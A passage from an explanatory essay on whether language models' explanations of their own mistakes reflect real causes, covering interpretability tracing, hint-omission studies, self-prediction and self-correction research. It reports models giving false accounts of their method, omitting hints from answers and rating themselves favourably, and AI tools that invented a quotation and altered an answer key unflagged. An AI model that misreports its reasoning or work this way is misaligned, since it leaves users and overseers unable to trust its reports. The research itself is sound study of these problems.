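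The explanations and the accuracy figures also come from different sets of sessions, because blind accuracy excludes the two other versions in which models explained themselves. This doesn't affect the calculation above, since the six models stay in the same order when accuracy is pooled over all three versions.

### Three pieces of paper

The study ran more than a thousand sessions but used only three texts. DeepSeek's 42 blind sessions give a fairly good idea of how it treats those texts, but almost no idea of how it would treat others. If the writers had included a 17-year-old with a casual style and a 45-year-old with a stiff one, DeepSeek might have ranked near the top. Lee calls the work a case study on one topic in one language and warns against using its accuracy figures as general rates. The study has no human comparison, so the task may be hard for people too. Guessing a stranger's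 age from a paragraph is also a narrow test of reliability, since people mostly use these models for other things.

The three matches in a session depend on one another, so the tests that treat them as separate observations, including those behind the confidence correlations, make the results look more certain than they are. Gemini explained itself in only 52 sessions, about half as many as most of the other models.

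The students' ages come from the record they made at the time, and the signed originals have since gone missing. There was no formal ethics review. Lee is now asking the writers for consent and will remove the text of anyone who declines. The study has only three texts, so each removal would lose a third of the material. Lee also reports that AI tools used in the analysis invented a quotation, changed an answer key without flagging it and made up a summary of a code review. A person caught each error before publication, and Lee says none affects the results.

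### The missing retest

The study ends with the models' explanations. Lee proposes continuing the same conversation after the reveal and explanation by showing the model the answers again in a new order, to see whether its diagnosis helps it do better.

A good score would mean very little if the model were retested on the same three answers, because it has just read who wrote each one. Failure would be more informative, since a model that couldn't use answers it had just been given would have a worse problem than stereotyping. A proper retest needs new texts by new writers. Only some should contain the same trap, or a model could do well by overcorrecting and attributing every formal answer to the youngest writer.

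It also needs comparison groups. Some sessions should skip the explanation and go from the reveal to the new texts, because seeing the right answers may be enough. Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* that models did better on mathematics problems, on average, when they saw wrong and right answers side by side *without* an explanation of the error. Other sessions should skip the reveal too, to show how well the model does on the new texts unaided.

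If DeepSeek did better after explaining itself than after the reveal alone, writing the diagnosis would have helped, and a user would have some reason to expect fewer mistakes of that kind in the rest of the conversation. If both groups improved equally, the improvement would have come from seeing the correct answers, and the explanation would have added nothing. If neither group improved, Lee's reading of the explanations as a genre of text would look much stronger. A model that improved on the trap but got worse on ordinary texts would have become more likely to reject its first guess in general, which is less useful than recognizing when that guess is likely to be wrong.

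Existing experiments make more than one of these results believable. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) had eight models write trick questions, explain why the faulty ones had failed, and try again. The same kind of fault came back in 97 of 120 cases. By contrast, in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to check their own verdicts for a named bias and then decide again, which improved the results in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias. In their weakest case, which looks rather like DeepSeek's, a wrong answer carried a made-up citation, and the model often recognised that the citation was fake but still declared its verdict unbiased. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected only 28 of its 106 wrong verdicts by checking them, compared with 62 when the prompt warned it about the bias beforehand.

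One more group would test whether models confess only when they have made an error. The researcher would tell a model that a *correct* guess was wrong and ask for an explanation. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that some models accept a false report of their own earlier choice and justify it. Apostolakis and colleagues found that when a student insisted that correct work was wrong, models rejected between 1.6% and 50% of the correct solutions to problems the models had solved themselves. If DeepSeek admitted to stereotyping just as readily after being falsely told it was wrong, its admissions after real errors would be little evidence of what had caused those errors.

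None of this would be expensive. If scores vary between sessions about as much as they would under random matching, about 40 sessions per group would usually be enough to detect a gain of 21 points, which is what GPT-5.6 Sol gained from the sentence about audience awareness. Finding enough new writers would be the harder part.

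## Whether the stated reason was the real cause

Lee could count the six models' wrong guesses but could not check whether stereotyping had caused them, which would have meant looking inside the models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked inside a model to check its explanation of a much simpler task. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to add 36 and 59 and reply in one word. It correctly replied 95. When they asked how it had got that, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the model had used a different one.

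### Tracing a sum through the network

A model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore build a *replacement model*, which uses more readable units called *features* in place of the neurons. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers work out what each feature responds to by looking at the texts that activate it. Many correspond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9.

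For a given prompt, the researchers start from the answer and calculate how much each active feature contributed to it, directly or through other features. They then drop the minor contributions, which leaves an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the main steps between prompt and answer.

The graph for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths, neither of which carries a 1. One combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to reach a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits. A feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

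The graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. To test such hypotheses, researchers suppress or swap features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues found the same last-digit feature active when the model filled in the year of an article from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When they swapped in a feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

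The evidence on where the model's explanation came from is less direct, because the researchers traced how the model produced the answer, not how it produced the sentence about carrying. They point out that a model learns to add and to explain addition in separate ways. It learns to add by whatever method gives correct sums, and it learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. That would account for the model's sentence, which anyone who saw "36 + 59 = 95" could have written. The sentence is also partly right, since the model did, in effect, look up 6 + 9.

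The same researchers showed that one model can give both true and false descriptions of its own working. They traced three pieces of reasoning that it wrote out before answering. In the first, it needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph confirmed that it had worked from the square root of 64. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In the third, the user had suggested an answer to the cosine problem, and the model worked backwards from that answer to find an intermediate step that would produce it. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's steps changed to match.

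How often it does either is unknown. The tracing method gives satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers have tried, and they chose to publish cases that worked. The arithmetic case also involved no error. The model was reliable at this sum but gave a false account of its method, so a false account isn't good evidence that a model is bad at the task.

### People who explain choices they did not make

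Psychologists have found something similar in people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a stall where 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position might have mattered, nearly all of them denied it.

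In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. Learning a related pair doubled the chance of the target answer (here "Tide"), from 10% to 20% on average. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they wrote that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

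Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked for the cause of their behaviour often use commonly held theories to pick a plausible one, without consulting any memory of the real cause. If so, someone who never took part in an experiment should be able to guess what the participants will say. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job application from a would-be crisis counsellor. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and measured how much each detail changed the readers' judgements of her. The readers then reported how much each detail had influenced them. Observers who had not seen the application estimated how such details would influence their own judgements.

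| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −.31 | .89 |

The readers identified almost perfectly what had shaped their view of her intelligence, but the observers, at .98, did just as well. It is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a report demonstrates awareness of a cause only if it is *more* accurate than an outside observer's.

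Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, went further and asked people to justify choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 such trials (13%). Including suspicions they mentioned afterwards, the figure was at most 26%.

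Raters found the reasons for these swapped choices as specific, emotional and confident as the reasons for real ones. Some participants cited a feature that only the rejected face had, so that feature can't have been why they chose the other face. A few cited features of the face they had originally picked, so their explanations kept some of the original reason.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they concede that some shoppers may have denied that position influenced them to avoid looking foolish. Critics have objected that Nisbett and Bellows used unsuitable statistical tests, and that their data show people have some access to their mental processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study tests the wrong thing, because introspection might reveal the process of deciding without revealing what caused it.

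The human evidence shows that people can give detailed, confident explanations without access to the real cause. It also suggests where a model's explanations could come from, since the training text is full of shared theories about why people do things. It can't establish that models confabulate as often as people or by the same mechanism. The experiments also involved influences that people had no reason to suspect, whereas many expert explanations concern something outside the expert's head. A mechanic who blames a cracked hose can point to the hose and doesn't need to introspect.

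### Hints that models leave out

Researchers can test a model's stated reasons without tracing its features if they supply the cause themselves, for example by adding a hint to the question. The false expert opinion in Eftekharizadeh's questions was such a hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the best-known experiment, in which Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two *reasoning models*, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They used multiple-choice questions with six types of hint, including an answer suggested by the user and an answer left in the question's metadata.

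The model answers each question once without the hint and once with it. If it switches to the hinted option, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a longer explanation was, if anything, less trustworthy.

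Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, with 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% of their cases (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025). How a model had been trained mattered more than its size. Models acknowledged hints least often when the hints appealed to consistency (35.5%) or came from the user (53.9%).

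The highest of these figures is far above what Chen and colleagues found, so omission isn't a fixed property of language models. But the rates depend on who or what judges whether a hint was acknowledged. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The 12 models also don't include any of the closed models behind the most popular chatbots, and all are at least several months old.

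A keyword count in Young's data is more relevant to the explanations that users read. Models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. Young interprets this as models recognising the hint's influence and suppressing mention of it in the answer. The answers may also omit the hint because they are shorter than the reasoning and leave out most things. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn what changed it. The rate of acknowledgement was lower still in Eftekharizadeh's results, which came from smaller models that had to explain themselves afterwards.

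This evidence concerns models omitting causes, which isn't quite the same as inventing them. Models may also acknowledge harmful influences more often than helpful ones. In a study of 445 logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this held more widely, explanations of errors would be more likely to name the real influence than explanations of correct answers. But this result comes from one model on one kind of puzzle.

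### Models as strangers to themselves

When a chatbot explains an error, it often also makes claims about its general behaviour. It may write that it tends to rush date calculations, or that it normally keeps its answer when a user objects. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested such general claims by asking models to predict their own behaviour.

The researchers tested nine models, three of them both with and without written reasoning. They used nine evaluations, which covered things like caving in to pushback, cheating for points, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. Each evaluation contains many situations. In the pushback test, for example, each situation is a school or university subject, and the researchers measure how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject when a user insists on a different one. The model then predicts the rate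 for each subject. A correlation of +1 between predicted and measured rates would mean that the model predicted perfectly where it was more likely to cave in, and 0 would mean that its predictions were unrelated to the measured rates.

| Information in the question | Correlation when asked about itself | Correlation when asked about capable AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 |
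| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 |

When the models had only a description to go on, their direct reports about themselves were almost worthless. The best method, asking the model which of two situations would bring out the behaviour more, reached only +0.22. Seeing the exact questions helped, but the models did at least as well when asked about AI agents in general rather than about themselves. Their predictions also fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25) nearly as well as their own (+0.27).

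The most natural explanation is that the models were describing a typical AI assistant, as Nisbett and Wilson's readers seem to have described a typical reader. When the researchers gave a model its own measured record on other situations, its predictions reached +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, a different model, reached +0.28 with the same record. Averaging other models' behavior, without asking the model anything, gave +0.53.

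Models did clearly rate themselves more favorably than AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description estimated their own rate to be about 15 percentage points lower. On a test of knowledge, where a high rate is good, they estimated their own rate to be higher. This is compatible with the contrition in Lee's study, because Lee had already told the models the right answers. A model that readily accepts blame for a known mistake may still underestimate how often it makes mistakes nobody has pointed out.

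On some of the tests with tools, as much as 97% of the measurable variation was specific to a model, so the models had individual behavior to know about. They had little on the knowledge test, where the figure was only about 4%. Larger models did not give detectably better direct reports. On the four evaluations that allow a comparison, the reports of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were better than those of smaller models by only 0.02, though the margin of error is wide enough to hide a modest improvement.

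When the models could see the exact questions, their predictions did add a little (+0.12) to what other models' behaviour already revealed. Blandfort and Pawar caution that this gain could come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge. Many of the individual correlations are also based on only 7 to 33 situations per model and test, so the averages are more trustworthy than any single correlation.

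### When models do use inside information

The best-known evidence on the other side also comes from prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Binder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model (trained it further) to predict its own responses to hypothetical prompts. They then trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model still predicted its own responses more accurately than the second model predicted them, which suggests that it drew on something that wasn't in the records.

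Blandfort and Pawar aren't fully convinced, because an imitator trained on limited records may be too weak a comparison. But they also suggest why both results could be right. Whatever determines a response to one prompt is present in the network's activations as it processes that prompt, and training can connect a report to it, whereas how often the model gives in across hundreds of history questions isn't present in any single pass through the network. When they fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour, the models learned to predict that behaviour in narrow ways. The training also changed the behaviour, so each model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before.

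If that is correct, an account of a single error is more likely to be true than a general statement about the model's habits, though the chance may still be small without special training. Song and colleagues (2025), whose work the same overview describes, asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models.

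Training can make models' self-reports much more accurate. Singh and colleagues review an experiment that gave two models random preferences by setting how much weight each feature of an option should have in a choice, as a tenant might weigh rent against location. Common sense could not help predict random weights, and the original models' guesses barely correlated with them (.10 and −.01). After training on examples of accurate self-report, the models' reports correlated with their actual weights at .74 and .75 on kinds of choice that this training had not covered. The training also improved their reports of preferences the experiment had not given them, raising correlations from .46 to .71 in one model and from .40 to .70 in the other.

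Singh and colleagues point to a gap in this evidence. The models may have learned a fact about themselves ("I care a lot about rent") and recited it, without observing anything about the decision in question. Similarly, a person may know from experience that they are bad with dates, which can be useful but doesn't explain what went wrong on a particular occasion.

Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain computations inside a network. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a model needs substantially less training data to learn to explain itself than to explain a different model. That is hard to explain if a model has no better access to its own computations than an outsider has. But a report can be correct without depending on the internal signal it describes. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that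 ordinary fine-tuning taught models to give reports that bypassed this signal. Altering the internal signals during training fixed the problem.

Lindsey's experiments on introspective awareness, described earlier, used models with no special training for the task. The "bread" test resembles the photograph trick, except that Claude Opus 4.1 disowned what it had not chosen, unlike most people in the photograph study. But anyone reading the transcript could have seen that "bread" was out of place. The stronger evidence is that altering the earlier activations changed the model's answer while the transcript stayed the same.

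In the test where models had to detect an inserted concept, Lindsey first told the model that "thoughts" might be inserted into its activations. The 20% success rate mentioned earlier applies only when Lindsey inserted the concept at the right layer and strength. In one trial, Lindsey inserted the activation pattern for text in capital letters, and the model reported an unexpected thought to do with loudness or shouting before the pattern had affected anything it wrote. The model also called the thought "overly intense", and Lindsey warns that details like this may be made up even when the detection is real. An account of an error could likewise contain one phrase that reflects the model's internal state and several that don't, and a reader couldn't tell them apart from the wording.

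The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems fair, since the clearest successes involved special training, deliberate changes to a model's activations, or both.

### What an outside reader could have written

Lindsey proposes that a report counts as introspective only if it is accurate and depends on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This dependence must also run through the inside of the network, not through text the model has already written, because anyone else could work out the answer from that text. Lindsey adds that the model must have registered the state in some way before reporting it, but the experiments support this only indirectly.

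Accuracy is the easiest of these to measure and to misread. Suppose the chatbot that answered 81 makes many such mistakes. In 80% of them (the numbers are invented) it counted both end dates, and in the other 20% it gave April 31 days. If it always blames the end dates, it will be right 80% of the time. But it would give that explanation whichever error it had made, so the explanation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no information about the cause of any particular mistake.

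Suppose that another chatbot makes the same mistakes but has some access to their causes. It blames April in 60% of the cases where April was at fault and in 10% of the cases where the end dates were. It is right 84% of the time overall, which looks like only a small improvement. But when it blames April, the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.10, or 6, so the probability that April was at fault rises from 20% to 60%. A user would then have good reason to start by checking the calendar for April.

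To find out which kind of chatbot they have, researchers need to compare it with an outside reader, as Nisbett and Wilson recommended for people. They could collect many wrong answers about dates and establish the cause of each by varying the months. They would then ask the chatbot to explain each error, and ask a different model to explain it from the same transcript. For a fair comparison, the outside model should be as capable as the chatbot and have had equivalent training. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap of this kind. A reviewer trained into a model flagged 96.6% of the faults that the model had learned to conceal, while a related model reading the same text flagged 46.1%. Some of that gap may come from the reviewer's training, which the related model did not have.

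If the chatbot identified the causes of its date errors more often than an equally good outsider, it would probably be using information from inside the network. Researchers could test this by altering the chatbot's activations while leaving the transcript unchanged, as Lindsey did, and checking whether the explanation changed. If the outsider did just as well, the chatbot's explanations might still be correct and useful, but a user could get the same help by pasting the conversation into another model.

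## Whether a model that can describe an error can catch it

In most of the cases so far, a person had found the mistake before the model explained it. The user had checked a calendar, Crane knew that his database was gone, and Lee told the six models who had written each answer. Noticing a mistake without such help is a different and more useful task, since people can't check everything a model writes.

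Early research found that models were bad at correcting their own errors. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) summarises two well-known papers from 2024. Huang and colleagues found that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes made it worse. Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the field and found no demonstration that models could correct themselves through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. These results left open whether models can't recognise their errors or can recognise them but don't act on them.

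### The same false claim from different sources

Chat software labels each piece of text in a transcript with a *role*. The system role holds the developer's instructions, the user role holds what the person writes, the assistant role holds the model's own output, and the tool role holds results from programs such as a calculator. The network can use these labels to distinguish its own words from the rest of the transcript.

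Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, used these labels to test why models overlook errors. They had a model work on a problem and then inserted a false claim into its reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96 (the correct product is 80). They let the model continue for two turns and kept only the problems where it hadn't pointed out the error. Then they asked it to audit its reasoning and name any errors. In some versions, they also repeated the false claim word for word just before this request, as a user message, a calculator's output, or an entry in the system's memory.

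Another model judged whether each reply explicitly rejected the false claim. The table shows how often replies did so on arithmetic problems, with 30 trials for each figure.

| Model | Only in its own reasoning | Repeated by the user | Repeated by a tool | Repeated in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
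| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B (a reasoning model) | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

Llama's rejections of the claim rose from 0 to 26 out of 30 trials, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 16 to 28. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one outside source produced a statistically significant increase in rejections. When the claim came from the user, Llama's rejection rate also rose from 0% to 93% on logic puzzles that take several steps to check, so the increase was not limited to sums that a model can quickly redo.

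Repeating the claim doesn't by itself explain the increase. When Chen and colleagues repeated it inside Qwen's own reasoning, the rate rose only from 17% to 23%. Warning Qwen that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3%. The role label doesn't fully explain the increase either. Putting the claim in brackets or behind a plain tag, without changing the role, raised the rate to 33–40%, while a system message with a nonsense word in place of "memory" raised it to only 30%. The increase seems to depend on the claim having a source the model recognises, as well as being set apart from the model's own reasoning.

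### Right answers without a flag

A model that doesn't reject the false claim may still avoid its consequences. When the claim appeared only in Llama's own reasoning, Llama never flagged it but still gave the right final answer 70% of the time. When the claim was repeated in memory, Llama flagged it 87% of the time and answered correctly 57% of the time. When a calculator repeated the claim, Llama flagged it 3% of the time and answered correctly 87% of the time. None of these differences in final answers was statistically significant, so they don't show that flagging errors makes answers worse. Still, how often a model flags errors is a poor guide to how often it works around them.

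Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could check the claim but had not learned to point out and reject a line of their own reasoning. A simpler influence may be the conventions of conversation, since people naturally contradict someone else's false claim, but a writer who spots a slip in a draft can just write the correct number. A silent repair is enough for a user who wants only the answer, but it is less satisfactory if another program will use the intermediate figure or if someone later reads the reasoning to find out what happened.

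The experiment has no trials in which the repeated claim was true, so we don't know how often the same treatment would make a model reject a correct step. This matters because models sometimes apologise for right answers. A simple instruction can also remove much of the scepticism. In a related test, Qwen adopted a false claim from memory in 3% of trials, but in 70% when the prompt told it to treat the memory as true and not verify it.

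A user's complaint puts a model in much the same position as Chen and colleagues' easier conditions did. When the user writes that 81 is wrong, the error reaches the chatbot in a message from someone else. We should expect a clear explanation at that point even from a model that would never have mentioned the error unprompted.

### The self-correction blind spot

Final answers can suffer too, at least when nobody asks the model to check. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, wrote an error into the beginning of a model's reply, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, and let the model continue. In a matching condition, the same error appeared in the user's message. Tsui then measured how often the model reached the right answer in each condition and calculated its *self-correction blind spot*:

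blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. A value of 0 means the model does equally well in both conditions. Because the measure is a ratio, a model that recovers from 8% and 2.8% also has a blind spot of 65%, although it recovers from only a tenth as many errors in each condition.

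The tests ranged from trivial questions to mathematics problems containing actual mistakes by language models. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. Among closed models, it was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to find the right answer. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five ordinary collections of example conversations, the typical example contained no such words, because people who write example answers leave out their false starts. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples written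 by reasoning models, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

Tsui found large differences in final answers, while Chen and colleagues found no significant ones, probably because they asked every model to audit its reasoning. Such a request, like the word "Wait", prompts a check that the model may not start on its own.

### Errors the models made themselves

Both experiments rely mainly on planted errors. These make the comparison fair, but they are often errors that the model would not have made and can easily recognise. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have known enough to catch more, but the result suggests that changing the apparent author helps much less with a model's real mistakes.

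An experiment at Amazon supports this. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) showed models their own first answers and asked them to agree or disagree. The prompt attributed each answer to "another annotator", so the models already had any advantage that comes from treating an answer as someone else's. One task was to choose which of four lines of reasoning led to a given answer to a mathematics question. On that task, none of the five main models did significantly better after seeing its first answer than when it answered again from scratch, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 2 points worse. People with no special expertise, given the same instructions, improved from 83% to 88%.

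Models did no better on two other tasks, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 53.0% to 54.8% on questions about the order of events. Tao and colleagues write that no model improved significantly on any task, but their statistical table marks this gain as significant.

Users can change the apparent author by pasting a model's work into a new conversation. Song tested this with 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, each with five planted errors. The model reviewed them once in the original session, a second time in that session, or in a fresh session where it saw only the finished text. Song scored each review with F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that match a planted error. F1 was 28.6% for the fresh-session review, 27.1% for a single review in the original session, and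 21.7% for a second review there.

The fresh session's lead over a second review was statistically significant, but its lead over a single review was not. Song first reported a clear advantage over both, then withdrew part of that claim after finding one run whose records could not be verified. Even the best review missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

### Models trained to check their work

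Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning much more, rewarding models for outputs that score well. If the reward depends on the final answer, a model can earn more by detecting a problem partway through and trying something else. Some projects reward correction directly. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), a model that fails a task writes a reflection and tries again, and if the second attempt succeeds, training rewards the reflection.

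Reasoning models have small blind spots in Tsui's tests, and some recover from errors in their own replies slightly better than from errors in the user's message. When Tsui planted an error in a reply from Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without written reasoning, the model reached the right answer 12% of the time without reasoning and 84% with it. Adding "Wait" raised the rate without reasoning to 87%. In a small check by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 rejected the false claim in all 57 trials, wherever the claim appeared. But Qwen3-30B, also with reasoning on, rejected the claim 53% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning and 83% when it was in memory, so reasoning doesn't always remove the difference.

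These gains concern errors that a model corrects before it finishes its answer. When models reviewed finished answers, Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's accuracy fell slightly, from 84.2% to 83.1%, and DeepSeek-R1's hardly changed. In the trick-question test by Weatherhead and colleagues, models marketed for reasoning gained no more from reflecting on their failures than the others did. A likely explanation is that a reasoning model has already checked its work before the user sees it, and a second check of the same kind will often miss the errors that the first one missed.

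### Detecting, locating and repairing

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) splits self-correction into detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the faulty step, and repairing it. Li gave three older models 500 of the harder problems from a set of school mathematics questions and collected their wrong answers. Each model then judged whether each of its wrong answers was correct. In separate tests, it tried to repair the answer, either without help or with a hint about which step was wrong, taken from its own attempt to locate the error.

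| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Detected | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with its own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94% | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |

Claude repaired almost three times as many errors as it detected. It apparently solved problems again and sometimes got them right without recognising that its first answer was wrong. GPT-3.5 detected most of its errors but repaired only about a quarter. At least for these models, skill at one part of self-correction is therefore weak evidence of skill at another.

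Li tested detection only on wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5's 82% may therefore reflect a tendency to call answers wrong more than an ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. The repair results have a similar gap, because nobody counted how many right answers the same request would have made wrong.

Li points out that the weaker models repaired a larger share of their errors, and proposes that strong models make fewer but deeper ones. This is plausible, because a model that gets 94% right has mostly hard problems left. But DeepSeek's 17% is 5 repairs out of 30, and three more would have put it level with GPT-3.5. The evidence that its errors were deeper also depends on the models' own labels, since they classified their mistakes as slips in calculation, faulty logic or misreadings of the problem. No person checked these labels,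 so they may be wrong. Li also writes that hints hurt every model, although the figures show that DeepSeek did better with them.

The weaker models do not become more reliable overall either. Even if asking the models to check their answers never turned a right answer into a wrong one, DeepSeek would still have 25 wrong answers out of 500, Claude 105 and GPT-3.5 123.

Tao and colleagues found nearly the opposite order when they removed the need for detection by telling each model that its answer was incorrect, without giving the right one. They then measured how often the model chose correctly. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would be right 33% of the time. The two least accurate models, Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B, scored only 17%. GPT-4o scored 33%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, and DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate, 41%. The tasks and instructions differ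 from Li's, so this doesn't refute Li's result, but it is a good reason not to assume that result holds generally. Three of the five models did no better than guessing, so merely telling a model that it is wrong may achieve little.

### Whether a written reflection improves the next attempt

A retest of Lee's six models would need a group that skips the explanation, and other researchers have already run such comparisons. Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, had nine models retry questions with and without an explanation of their errors. GPT-4 first answered 78.6% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. Retrying the missed questions after being told only that its answers were wrong raised its total to 82.7%. When the prompt also included its own explanation of each error, the total reached 87.6%. GPT-4 thus corrected 19% of its missed questions without an explanation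 and 42% with one.

GPT-4 had seen the correct answers when it wrote its explanations, so this result is weaker evidence for explanations than it looks. Renze and Guven removed the answers from the text before the retry, but acknowledge that the explanations could still point towards them indirectly. Someone who has read the answer key can write a helpful hint without understanding the original mistake. Even with this advantage, Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better with an explanation (81.2%) than with a plain notice (81.3%).

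Later experiments withheld the answer key. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared *Reflexion*, in which an agent writes an account of each failure and reads it before trying again, with plain retries that carried nothing over from earlier attempts. Both started from the same failed first attempt and had six attempts in total. Reflexion did better in four of the six combinations of model and task and worse in two. In a simulated online shop, it raised GPT-5.4 nano's success rate from 39% to 55% but lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX's from 50% to 46%. Agents in the plain retries weren't told that the previous attempt had failed, so some of Reflexion's gains could come from that knowledge alone.

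A wrong diagnosis can keep an agent trying the wrong approach. In another experiment by Bai and colleagues, on 134 simulated household tasks, agents that always read their reflections completed 15 tasks that agents without reflections failed, but failed 13 that those agents completed. Agents that read their reflections about three-quarters of the time did best, completing 81% of tasks, compared with 76% for agents that always read them and 75% for agents that never did. Bai and colleagues conclude that agents need to explore alternatives as well as follow the lesson they drew from a failure.

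Potamitis and Arora (2025), in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, found that, on the same budget, simple step-by-step prompting with plain retries usually solved more problems than Reflexion, because writing and rereading reflections uses tokens that could go toward more attempts. They expect Reflexion to overtake it on programming tasks with a larger budget. Plain retrying also needs something outside the model to recognise a right answer and stop.

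Reflection seems to help most when the feedback is specific. In *DecompGym* (2026), models design algorithms that solve large optimisation problems by splitting them into parts. After 119 failed first attempts, one retry with reflection succeeded 94 times, compared with 67 times for one fresh attempt. But a reflecting model also read a judge's reasons for rejecting the first attempt, while a model making a fresh attempt started again from the original task. The judge rejected 63 of the fresh attempts for claiming without proof that their solutions were optimal, which a model could avoid after reading the complaint. It is therefore unclear how much the model's own diagnosis added.

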